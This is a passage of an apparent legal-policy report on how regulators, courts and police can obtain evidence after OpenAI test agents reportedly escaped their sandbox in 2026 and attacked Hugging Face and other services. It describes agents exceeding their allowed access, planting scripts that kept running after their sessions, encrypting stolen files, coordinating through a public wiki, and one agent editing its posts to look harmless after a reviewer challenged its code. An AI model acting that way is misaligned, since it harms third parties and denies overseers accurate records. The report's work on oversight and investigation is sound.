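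Alabama has subpoenaed all materials about the prototype, and the subpoena defines documents broadly enough that the state's lawyers could argue that it covers the model's weights. They would be unwise to insist on delivery, because Alabama would then have to guard a model that escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, and would need expensive hardware to run it. A supervised test on the company's premises would produce more useful evidence with less danger.

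### Court orders

A judge in a lawsuit can enforce demands for evidence and order the company to change its conduct. California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI spends in a day on searching its records. A court could reach a much higher figure by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. Even then, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

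The suit also gives California a better tool than its subpoena. The state's rules of civil procedure let a party demand to inspect, test or sample electronic records as well as read them, so Bonta could ask to run the prototype.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A temporary injunction takes effect before trial, so the state normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm. If Uthmeier succeeded, then to keep working on those models OpenAI would have to accept outside oversight before anyone had proved that it broke the law.

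In the EU, the Commission can order changes without going to court. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that disobeys.

The position of each inquiry in December 2026 was as follows.

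| Authority | Instrument | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Subpoena, 24 August | OpenAI promised the authorities its technical report, which it published on 26 August |
| California | Subpoena, announced 30 September | Lawsuit filed on 16 November; no ruling on the allegations |
| Delaware | Subpoena, reported 2 November | Investigation open |
| Florida | Application for a temporary injunction | Application filed |
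| FTC | Civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, 14 October | Executive testimony and demands to other organisations planned |
| US Senate subcommittee | Letters, 9 September | Deadlines of 24 September and 1 October passed |
| European Commission | Requests under the AI Act | First requests sent in August |
| Australian Parliament | Committee hearing | Hearing held on 6 October |

### Relevance, burden and trade secrets

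A developer resisting a demand in the United States will usually argue first that the material is not relevant. Under the *Morton Salt* test, this objection is weak against a demand about other incidents if the authority can link them to a law it enforces. It is stronger against Alabama's request for complaints about "any model testing", which has no date range and could include a researcher's complaint about a test that harmed nobody.

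How well a developer can argue that a demand is too burdensome depends on what the authority asks for. American courts expect a company under investigation to accept some disruption. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a company objecting to the burden must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. OpenAI could make a serious case against producing all 50 petabytes of the records it is searching, but it would find it much harder to object to handing over the search results, because it has already paid for the search.

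In the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, the plaintiffs sought 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million, then objected to handing over the whole sample, partly because of users' privacy. A magistrate judge ordered it in November 2025 to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's privacy argument would be weaker still for transcripts of its internal tests.

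Trade secrets rarely justify a complete refusal to disclose. An American judge can limit who sees a document and forbid them to use it outside the case, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect source code and confidential business information. These protections matter because a prototype's training methods may be very valuable to competitors. They also weaken the argument for redaction. California complains that OpenAI blacked out parts of messages it had sent to other organisations. Even if some redactions protect victims, OpenAI could show the attorney general the full text under a confidentiality agreement.

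### Legal privilege and outside forensic reports

Privilege is a stronger defence, since a privileged document can stay out of an investigation entirely. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. The separate work-product rule protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. OpenAI's transcripts and network logs would have existed without any lawyers, so sending them to a law firm does not make them privileged.

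Reports by outside specialists are harder to classify, and the best-known decision is *In re Capital One* (2020). In July 2019 Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken the data of about 100 million Americans. The bank already had a contract with the security company Mandiant for help with such incidents. Its outside lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same kind of work, but with Mandiant reporting to them. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank claimed it was work product.

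A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge agreed. They considered whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Several facts counted against the bank:

- the new agreement described essentially the same services as the old one;
- the bank first paid Mandiant from a fee that it had classed as a business expense, not a legal one;
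- it shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

Companies can structure an investigation to avoid having to disclose some of its findings. After the retailer Target's 2013 data breach, one team investigated for ordinary business reasons while another worked for the company's lawyers. In 2015 a federal judge let Target withhold most of the second team's material. Some lawyers ask investigators not to write a report, which protects the company in court but leaves its engineers with less to learn from.

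Legal privilege also varies with the authority. Congressional committees and the Australian Senate do not accept that they are bound by it, although they often respect it. In competition cases, the EU's courts have protected only communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe. If they apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could demand advice that OpenAI received from its in-house lawyers or its American law firm.

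CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI is the most likely subject of a privilege dispute. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, which favours privilege. But in August OpenAI described a review "along with external advisors" whose findings it would publish and share with governments. Under the reasoning in *Capital One*, a judge might decide that the technical findings are not protected because OpenAI needed them anyway, to repair its systems and reassure the public. The lawyers' own notes and advice would remain protected. *Capital One* was decided by a Virginia district court, which other courts do not have to follow, and much would depend on the contract with CrowdStrike and on who received its findings.

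OpenAI would find it harder to claim privilege over its dealings with METR and Redwood, because the investigators set out to inform the public. Alabama demanded every document relating to the July attack and all earlier versions of each. That should include the investigators' confidential draft and OpenAI's comments on it. With those, the state could check whether OpenAI's redactions removed anything important to the investigators' conclusions.

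## Evidence held by cloud providers and other third parties

Even a full answer to every subpoena would leave gaps in the record of the July attack, because OpenAI's transcripts are incomplete and contain false entries. Much of the attack also took place on computers that OpenAI did not own. The organisations that run those computers have their own records, but a 1986 US privacy law limits what they can hand over and to whom.

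### Who held what in 2026

Much of Hugging Face's evidence about the AI agents' intrusion came from a machine outside its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of a detailed timeline that it published in late July. Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents had taken over a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) at the cloud company Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. They reconstructed the agents' actions from the logs and matched those actions with records from their own servers.

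The earliest action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the main attack. That was the evening of 8 July in California, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that its agents first reached the internet on 8 July.

The sandbox belonged to one of Modal's customers. Curi reported that it was tied to a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI's report names as CyberGym. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had published an address that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes, and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. Only Modal has the records to prove that the platform was not compromised, because neither OpenAI nor the customer can see what happened in other customers' sandboxes.

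The table lists the main holders in the 2026 incidents and the records they held or would normally hold.

| Holder | Records | What they could add to the developer's or tester's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Server logs and the files that agents uploaded | Which commands worked, and what left its systems |
| Modal | When each sandbox ran, and its network connections | Whether agents got from one customer's sandbox into another's |
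| Modal's customer | Its application's log of commands | What agents ran there, including activity missing from OpenAI's transcripts |
| "Organization 1", the storage company | Uploads and downloads for the account where agents kept files | Whether OpenAI saved everything before removing it, and whether strangers had copied it |
| GitHub | Edit history and account details | What an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test wrote before it changed its posts |
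| The German wiki's host | Edit history and visitors' internet addresses | When visitors from OpenAI's addresses first looked at the posts |
| Microsoft | Which customer was using each Azure address | Whether OpenAI controlled the machines that made the edits |
| Irregular, the testing contractor | The set-up and instructions for its tests | What the models could actually reach, whatever their instructions told them |

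A transcript records what an agent asked a tool to do and what the tool returned, but the system the tool acted on may hold more evidence. OpenAI describes a script that agents planted on Hugging Face's servers, which collected new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results. Such a script can keep running after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had set up automatic triggers to send information to the message board after their own runs ended. Even a complete set of transcripts might not include everything these programs did.

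Outside records also help when an agent tries to hide what it did. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the agent in the UK test edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after a reviewer challenged its code. An investigator should therefore ask GitHub for the earlier versions, because the agent may have edited the current page.

Some evidence ended up with companies that had no part in the attack. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that its monitoring tools came across two public repositories where agents had left their own tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer listed 544 items and retrieved 510. The uploads took place over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, also had copies because Hugging Face sends it uploads for checking.

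These files are relevant to the dispute about the agents' motives. They include tools for reading stored disk backups, listing everything in a cloud account and getting into a database. HiddenLayer found that these tools went well beyond what an agent would need to look for test answers. But the files can't settle the dispute, because they don't record why the agents built these tools. They also cover only part of one day, and HiddenLayer could not read many of them because the agents had encrypted them.

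The repositories also contained a working credential for Amazon's cloud, which anyone watching them could have copied and used until it expired. A log entry made with that credential is therefore weak evidence that an agent was responsible, unless investigators can find the matching action in OpenAI's transcripts. Investigators can use outside records to find gaps in a developer's account of events, but they may need that account to interpret the records.

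Investigators first have to find out which third parties hold evidence. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named any of the four affected services beyond Hugging Face, and Modal's role became public only when Modal confirmed it. OpenAI's report mentions other services that agents misused, including a website that takes screenshots of web pages, a tool for testing web requests, and sites where anyone can paste text. Small services like these may delete their logs within days. In their first demand to the developer, investigators should therefore ask for a list of every outside service the agents contacted.

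### Voluntary help

Third parties often help without any legal demand. In the UK case, GitHub helped with the clean-up, suspended the agent's account and confirmed that it had broken the site's terms. Hugging Face identified its attacker on 20 July partly because it told OpenAI that the same storage account had turned up in its own investigation, and a court order would have taken much longer.

Cooperation is harder when one company might have to pay the other. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million and for the agents' traces, or detailed records. Before OpenAI's technical report came out, eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. A company that shares evidence voluntarily can also choose what to share. Modal, for example, has more reason to publish evidence that its platform stayed secure than evidence that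 it did not.

Cleaning up can destroy evidence, as it did on the German wiki. OpenAI says it preserved the files on Organization 1's service and then removed them from public view. Investigators should ask the service for its own copy, if it still has one, and compare it with OpenAI's.

A company may also want to help and find that the law forbids it.

### What the Stored Communications Act protects

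Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when few people stored much data with third parties. It applies to companies that offer the public messaging, storage or computing power. The Act restricts what these companies may disclose about their customers and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. Customers can sue a company that breaks the rules, so providers tend to be cautious about disclosing data.

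| Kind of information | Examples from an agent's sandbox | What a government investigator needs to compel the provider | Whether the provider may give it to a private party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Commands, files, messages and the agent's saved reasoning | In practice, a search warrant | Only with consent or under a narrow exception |
| Account records | How much data the sandbox sent, and usually which addresses it contacted | A warrant, the customer's consent, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Yes |
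| Subscriber details | Name, address, means of payment, session times and assigned internet addresses | A subpoena is enough | Yes |

The Act's text protects contents less strictly than the table suggests, since it lets an agency with a suitable subpoena obtain some stored contents if it notifies the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large providers now generally insist on one. The court did not consider the logs of a computing service. An agency could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to those logs, but it should expect opposition.

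To get a warrant, a criminal investigator must persuade a judge that a crime has probably occurred and that the provider probably has evidence of it. An agency that can bring only civil cases, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cannot apply for one, and neither can private litigants. The Act contains no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits, and courts have repeatedly refused to let parties use them to get contents from a provider.

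A provider may give account records to a private party, but may give them to an American government body only if the customer consents or another exception applies. If Hugging Face sued over the attack, it could subpoena Modal for a list of the sandbox's connections, but an attorney general running a civil investigation could not compel Modal to produce the same list without the customer's consent.

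Even subscriber details can be hard to get once a government body has filed suit. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), a federal judge refused to enforce the FTC's subpoena for the identities of two email users. The Stored Communications Act lets government bodies obtain such details with administrative, grand jury or trial subpoenas, and the judge held that a pretrial discovery subpoena was none of these. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but California, which sued OpenAI in November, might still prefer to request subscriber details with the investigative subpoenas it was already using.

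The Act has exceptions for a provider that needs to protect its own rights or property, and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Hugging Face, itself a provider, could probably rely on the first when it gave police evidence of the break-in. An attorney general investigating months later can rarely claim an emergency.

Whether an escaped agent's break-in is a crime therefore affects what evidence investigators can get, even if nobody is ever convicted. Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody acted with the required intent, which is difficult when the developer did not want the attack to happen. But when Hugging Face reported the intrusion in July, it looked like an ordinary hack by an unknown attacker, and federal investigators could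 probably have easily gotten a warrant for the Modal logs. After OpenAI came forward, it became harder to say who might have committed a crime.

Any federal, state or local government body can send a provider a preservation request, which requires it to keep the records it has for 90 days while the investigator seeks a subpoena, order or warrant. The provider does not have to record anything new. The request does not need a judge's approval, and the law's wording does not limit it to criminal cases. The investigator can renew it for another 90 days. If a state had sent Modal a request on 3 August, when 15 states told OpenAI to keep its records, the first period would have ended on 1 November. California filed its suit two weeks later, so without a renewal the evidence could have been lost before the case started.

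A judge can also forbid the provider to tell anyone, including the customer, about a demand if there is reason to believe that disclosure would lead to a harm such as destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses or serious damage to the investigation. Microsoft sued the Department of Justice in 2016 over secrecy orders that had no end date, and dropped the case after the department told prosecutors to limit most such orders to a year. A secrecy order would achieve little against a developer that already knows it is under investigation, unless investigators suspect that somebody there is deleting logs.

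### Whether the Act covers an agent's logs

The Act does not cover every company that holds evidence about an agent. OpenAI's package server was for its own use, so the Act's limits, which apply to services offered to the public, do not protect the agents' message board. Irregular tests models for developers under contract and does not rent out computers to the public, so an ordinary subpoena should be enough to obtain its test records. Modal sells computing power to anyone who signs up, so it is clearly the kind of company Congress had in mind.

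Whether a person or a machine produced the data matters little, because the Act borrows a definition of electronic communication that covers almost any transfer of data and doesn't require a person to have written it. Contents means anything that concerns a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". An agent's commands, the replies it got and messages between agents would all seem to qualify.

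Web addresses are harder to classify. In *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the addresses browsers had automatically passed on in that case were records, not contents. It accepted that an address containing a person's search terms might be different. All summer, agents used addresses in ways that made them hard to classify. On the German wiki, they posted messages by requesting specially written addresses, so a list of the pages they requested would also contain their messages. A provider could reasonably insist on a warrant for the full addresses and treat only the names of the sites as account records.

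Courts do not appear to have decided how the Act applies to an intruder's activity in a customer's sandbox. For storage and computing services, the Act protects material that the provider received from the customer and holds on the customer's behalf. The agents in Modal's case were uninvited, so an investigator could argue that their commands were never the customer's communications. Modal could answer that the commands arrived through the customer's application and ran on the customer's account. Modal's reading is safer for a provider that fears a lawsuit. The customer could settle the matter by consenting to disclosure.

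It is also unclear whether the Act protects material that the provider uses for its own purposes. In 2024 a California appeals court ruled that Snap and Meta could not rely on the Act to resist a subpoena, because they used their customers' content in their own businesses. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. If the appeals court's reasoning applied widely, the Act might not protect logs held by a cloud company whose contract lets it train models on them. Many business contracts forbid such training.

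Public posts raise fewer problems. The California Supreme Court held in 2018 that people who post publicly on social media in effect consent to disclosure of the post. The agents' wiki pages and HiddenLayer's files were open to anyone, so investigators could collect them without a warrant. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki's original server logs exposed people's internet addresses, so investigators may need to redact these before publishing the logs.

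### Going through the customer

Investigators can avoid most of these problems by demanding the data from the customer, because the Act restricts providers, not their customers. American courts generally treat a company as controlling any records it has a right to obtain, wherever they are stored. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a paging company held text messages sent by city officials. The judge ruled that the city controlled the messages because it could consent to their release, and that it had to give that consent.

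Prosecutors often start with the customer too. In 2017 the Department of Justice advised them to ask an organisation for its cloud data before going to its provider, unless this would compromise the investigation. The organisation knows which files are relevant and can claim privilege over its lawyers' advice, whereas the provider would have to hand over everything.

The customer can also direct the provider to send the records straight to the investigator. This is better when the customer is a developer under investigation, because its staff do not select the data. A useful consent form would identify the account, the dates and the kinds of record, and cover backups and records of deletion.

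Courts disagree about whether a user's consent requires a provider to disclose the contents of communications. In 2012 a federal judge in California held that consent permits disclosure but does not require it. Two years later a California appeals court held that a judge can enforce a subpoena to the provider once the user has consented. The Act lets the government require disclosure of account records if the customer consents.

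The customer may have something to hide, so an investigator should send the provider a preservation request before contacting the customer. Otherwise, someone could delete the only other copy of the evidence before the request arrives.

### An example: a developer's missing logs

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents sandboxes from a cloud company for its safety tests, and an agent escapes and damages a hospital's booking system. The state's attorney general opens a civil investigation and subpoenas the agent's logs. The developer replies that its copy is missing six hours from the night of the escape because the sandbox had reset. The attorney general is not sure whether to believe this.

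1. The attorney general sends the cloud company a preservation request the same day, naming the account and asking it to keep logs, backups and deletion records. The company keeps whatever still exists.
2. The office then sends an administrative subpoena for subscriber details. These confirm who rented the sandbox and when it was in use. If the company accepts that a sandbox's running times are session times, the list will also reveal whether the sandbox really stopped and restarted that night.
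3. The office orders the developer to obtain the cloud company's copy and to consent to direct delivery. The developer has a contract with the cloud company and can download the material itself, so it would struggle to argue that the copy is out of its control.
4. If the developer refuses, the attorney general asks a court to enforce the subpoena. A judge can hold the developer in contempt, or treat the refusal as a reason to doubt its account if the case goes to trial.
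5. If the subscriber details or other evidence suggest that somebody deleted the logs on purpose, the office can consider a criminal investigation. It could then ask for a warrant for the contents and an order to stop the cloud company telling the developer.

The office would need good grounds to open a criminal case, because judges and defence lawyers are suspicious of officials who do so to get evidence for a civil one. Secrecy rules can also stop grand jury material from reaching the civil team.

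The cloud company's copy may not fill the gap. If it recorded only the machine's running times and network traffic, the attorney general would learn that the sandbox sent, say, four gigabytes to an outside address at 3 a.m., but not what the agent was doing. The records would still show that the agent was active during the missing hours, and the office could use the address to identify which outside company to approach next.

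If the sandbox belongs to an unrelated customer, as it did at Modal, the developer cannot consent on that customer's behalf. The attorney general would have to subpoena the customer, who may be embarrassed at having left the sandbox open but has less to lose than the developer. If the customer is in another state, the attorney general may need a court there to enforce the subpoena.

### Cloud providers under the EU AI Act

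The EU AI Act mainly regulates companies by their role in supplying or using an AI system, as providers, deployers, importers, distributors or manufacturers that build AI into their products. A company that only rents out computers is none of these, even if an agent runs on its machines. Under Article 91, the Commission can request information about general-purpose models only from their providers, so it could not use that power to demand sandbox logs from Modal.

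A cloud company can have more than one role. Microsoft supplies its own AI products, and a cloud company that resells other developers' AI systems in the EU may count as a distributor. Duties apply separately to each product, so Microsoft does not become responsible for an agent on Azure just because it is the provider of a different system.

Article 25 requires a company that supplies tools or services used in a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the system's provider, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This rule could cover a cloud contract, but the cloud company would owe its help to the provider, not to the authorities.

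Authorities can also seek evidence from the AI system's provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A provider that stores its logs with a cloud company still controls them in any ordinary sense, so an authority can demand them from the provider under Article 21. Deployers have a similar duty to keep logs. But an authority would probably get nothing this way about a machine that the agents had broken into, because neither the provider nor the deployer would control that machine's logs.

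Other European laws apply to cloud companies but do not fill this gap. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires them to report significant incidents affecting their own services and lets authorities demand evidence about their security. A break-in to one customer's badly secured application would probably not count as a significant incident if the cloud platform itself was unharmed. The Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to respond when a national authority orders them to provide information about a customer, but the authority's power to issue the order must come from another law. Police and criminal courts have such powers, but an AI regulator may not.

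### Whether cloud providers should have a direct duty

Nobody was required to keep the records at Modal for investigators. A law could address this by requiring cloud companies to keep records of AI activity and disclose them to an authority after a serious incident.

The strongest reason for such a duty is that the developer would not control the copy. Developers can delete records or interpret them in their own favor, and agents can tamper with them. A cloud provider's record of activity on an account avoids most of these problems. On 19 July, for example, agents set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment that may have exposed some of its systems to the internet. OpenAI's cloud provider would normally have logged each change to the account. An authority with access to that log could check OpenAI's version of events without relying on OpenAI.

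A duty would also help identify unknown agents. The German wiki's moderator could see visits from Azure addresses but could not find out who was behind them. Microsoft could have matched the addresses to a customer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that outside investigators depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the model, and that there is no standard way to disclose evidence. They also list transferring evidence between organisations, with a record of who has handled it, among the field's open problems. A legal duty could set a common format for disclosing and transferring evidence.

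A duty to keep records of "AI activity" also faces serious objections. A cloud company usually can't tell whether an AI agent, a person or an ordinary program is using a sandbox. The agents' traffic may have looked to Modal like any other use of an application that its customer had opened to the public. The duty would push companies to inspect their customers' work to find out what counts, or to keep records of everything.

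The EU tried something similar in a 2006 directive, which required telephone and internet companies to keep data about their customers' communications, though not the contents, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the EU annulled it in 2014 because it covered practically everybody, including people with no link to any suspected crime. A rule covering every cloud customer would invite the same challenge, and the stored data would be attractive to thieves. Cloud providers would also pass on the cost of storage to their customers, although the Stored Communications Act generally makes the government reimburse providers for collecting the data it demands.

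The duty would also miss some of the most important cases, because large developers increasingly run their own data centres, where no outside company keeps a separate log. It would give some of them another reason to move sensitive tests there.

A much narrower rule could avoid most of these problems. It could require developers to tell the cloud company which accounts they use to test agents with safeguards switched off. For those accounts alone, the company would keep a record of each run for six months, showing when it started and ended and what outside connections it made, but none of its contents. If each record took five kilobytes, a million runs would need about five gigabytes, a ten-millionth of the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is searching. Runs that contact thousands of addresses would need more, but cost would still be a weak objection.

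Keeping the records would not be enough in the United States, because the Stored Communications Act would still stop the cloud company from giving them to a civil investigator. Congress could create an exception, but it would be simpler to require developers, as a condition of running such tests, to consent in advance to the release of these records after a serious incident. The cloud company would then know that it could lawfully hand them over, and the developer could not use its consent to bargain.

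Advance consent would cover only the developer's own accounts. In July, it would have given investigators the cloud records of OpenAI's test environment, but not those of the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents used to attack Hugging Face. A civil investigator would still have had to ask the customer for those records.

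## Evidence held in another country

A civil investigator who has to ask a cloud customer for its records may find that the customer is abroad. Agents visit whichever websites are useful for their task, so a single test can leave evidence subject to several countries' laws within minutes. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, OpenAI was in California, while the server and the agency that ran it, Services Australia, were in Australia. Services Australia could examine its own logs, but OpenAI held the agent's transcript.

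A government can demand evidence from people and companies within its jurisdiction, but it cannot collect evidence in another country without that country's consent. Governments have agreed on several ways around this limit, nearly all of them for criminal cases. This is a serious problem for AI incidents, because many of the people who investigate them are not police.

### Mutual legal assistance

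Mutual legal assistance is the formal system by which one government collects evidence for another's criminal case. It usually rests on a treaty, and the one between Australia and the United States has been in force since 1999. An Australian request for an American company's records goes through five steps:

1. The police describe the suspected offence and explain why the records matter.
2. The Attorney-General's Department in Canberra checks the request and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
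3. American government lawyers check it against the treaty and their own law, and often ask for more detail.
4. A federal prosecutor obtains a subpoena or, for the contents of a customer's communications, asks a judge for a search warrant.
5. The company gives the records to the American authorities, who forward them to Australia.

The fourth step causes much of the difficulty. Foreign police who want a warrant must meet the American standard of proof, even if the crime, suspect and victim are all in their own country and only the email company is American. In 2013, President Obama's surveillance review panel estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, a request sent on 10 September 2026, the day OpenAI notified Services Australia, would produce records around July 2027.

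While police prepare a formal request for evidence, they can ask the other country to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. They can do this through a 24-hour contact point under the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, which Australia and the United States have both joined.

The slow procedure also protects people, because a judge in the company's own country can refuse to help a foreign government that is pursuing, say, a journalist. Any faster system needs another way to prevent such abuse.

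### The CLOUD Act and its agreements

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that the warrant had no effect in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, before the Supreme Court could rule.

The first part of the Act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. Federal agents with a warrant can therefore demand the contents of a sandbox whether it is in Frankfurt or Oregon. But the Act did not change the legal process investigators must obtain first, so an attorney general with only a civil case still cannot get the contents in either place.

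The second part deals with requests from abroad. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications to foreign governments. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to lift this bar for a country that signs an agreement and protects privacy and civil liberties well enough. That country's authorities can then send orders directly to American companies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. An order from either country must meet these main conditions:

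- it concerns a serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least three years;
- it names a specific person, account, device or other identifier;
- a judge or other independent authority can review it;
- it does not target an American citizen, resident or company, or anyone in the United States.

The Department of Justice has told Congress that British authorities sent American providers more than 20,000 requests in the agreement's first two years, while American authorities sent 63 to British providers. The agreement is much less useful for investigating a laboratory's escaped agents, because it was designed for cases such as a British suspect who uses an American messaging service. If the agent belongs to OpenAI, the natural target is OpenAI, an American company, so British police would have to go back to mutual legal assistance. They could still use the agreement to obtain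 the account of a British person who had told an agent to break into something.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

EU countries now have a similar system among themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on European Production Orders and European Preservation Orders* (2023), or e-Evidence Regulation, lets a judicial authority in one country send an order straight to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) describes this as a faster alternative to mutual legal assistance and the EU's earlier system of investigation orders. The Regulation has applied throughout the EU except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* (2026).

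The EU's e-evidence rules also cover American companies that offer services in the EU. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues* (2026) reports that since February providers have had to appoint a representative in an EU country. A French judge can therefore reach an American cloud company through its office in Dublin, for example.

A production order requires the provider to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A preservation order requires it to keep data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a request for the data, the provider must keep the data for as long as necessary for the request. The request can be for mutual legal assistance, so a preservation order can also protect evidence during that slower procedure.

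The narrow definition of an emergency requires an imminent threat to somebody's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure whose disruption would create such a threat. An agent shutting down a hospital's emergency department would probably qualify, but an agent reading files on a statistics portal would not.

The conditions for a production order depend on the data, according to the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*.

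| | Subscriber details, and internet addresses needed only to identify a user | Other traffic data, and contents |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue or approve the order | A judge, court or public prosecutor | A judge or court |
| Which crimes | Any | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed offences, including hacking |
| Whether the provider's host country can object beforehand | No | Usually yes, unless the crime and the person are both connected with the country that issues the order |

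Where the host country has a say, it has ten days to refuse, and the provider normally waits. It can refuse on four grounds:

- immunity, legal privilege or press freedom protects the data;
- in exceptional cases, the order would clearly breach a fundamental right;
- a court has already dealt with the same person for the same offence;
- the conduct is not a crime in the host country, unless it is on a list of serious offences and carries at least three years in the country that issued the order.

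In an emergency, the provider sends the data first, and the host country has 96 hours to object. If it objects, the investigators must delete the data or limit their use of it. Countries must be able to fine a provider that ignores an order up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

These orders would help a prosecutor get a cloud company's records of a sandbox, but they have gaps that matter for AI incidents. They cover only data connected with services the provider offers in the EU. OpenAI's transcripts of its internal tests probably fall outside that, since nobody in the EU uses those tests as a service. Also, when a provider stores data for a public authority, only investigators in that authority's country can use a production order to get it. A German prosecutor could not obtain a Spanish ministry's cloud records this way, even if the same agent had attacked both countries.

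Regulators cannot use the orders, because the Regulation applies only to criminal cases. The European Commission can investigate general-purpose models without them, because the AI Act requires providers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can send its demands to that representative and impose fines without American help.

Nobody knows yet whether investigators will get data within ten days in practice. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found that the Netherlands and many other countries had significant gaps in their preparation on the day the rules took effect. The Commission does not have to publish its first annual figures until June 2028.

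### How Australia could seek OpenAI's records

OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia and send "supporting evidence" when it reported the Medicare access, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Accepting would be the quickest way to get evidence, but Australian investigators might want more than OpenAI chose to send, such as the complete transcript, the agent's instructions, and a search for other runs that had tried Australian sites. The same agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

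| Investigator | Route to the records | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Police | A preservation request, then mutual legal assistance | They must be investigating a crime, and the request may take many months |
| Regulator, such as the Privacy Commissioner | A notice to OpenAI under Australian law, possibly with help from an American court or the FTC | The incident must come within the regulator's own law, and American help is discretionary |
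| Parliamentary committee | An invitation to OpenAI, a summons to anybody in Australia, or a request for the Australian government's records | It cannot compel anyone abroad |

The Australian Federal Police would gain little from the CLOUD Act agreement, because OpenAI is an American company. The suspected crime might not be serious enough either, since the basic Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data has carried a maximum sentence of two years. The police would have to use mutual legal assistance, which could be easier than usual in one respect. The transcript of an internal test is OpenAI's own business record rather than a customer's private communication, so American prosecutors might be able to get it with a subpoena instead of a warrant. The police would still have to identify a possible offence, and the Australian offence requires intent, which is as hard to show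 here as under American hacking law.

The Privacy Commissioner can demand information from foreign companies that do business in Australia, but only when investigating a possible misuse of personal information. OpenAI told reporters that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Commissioner might want the transcript to check this claim, but would first have to justify opening an investigation.

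A company can also delay a case by disputing that Australian law applies to it. In March 2020 the Commissioner sued Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained users' data. Facebook's American parent argued that it did not do business in Australia. It took that argument to the High Court, and the case could not proceed until March 2023.

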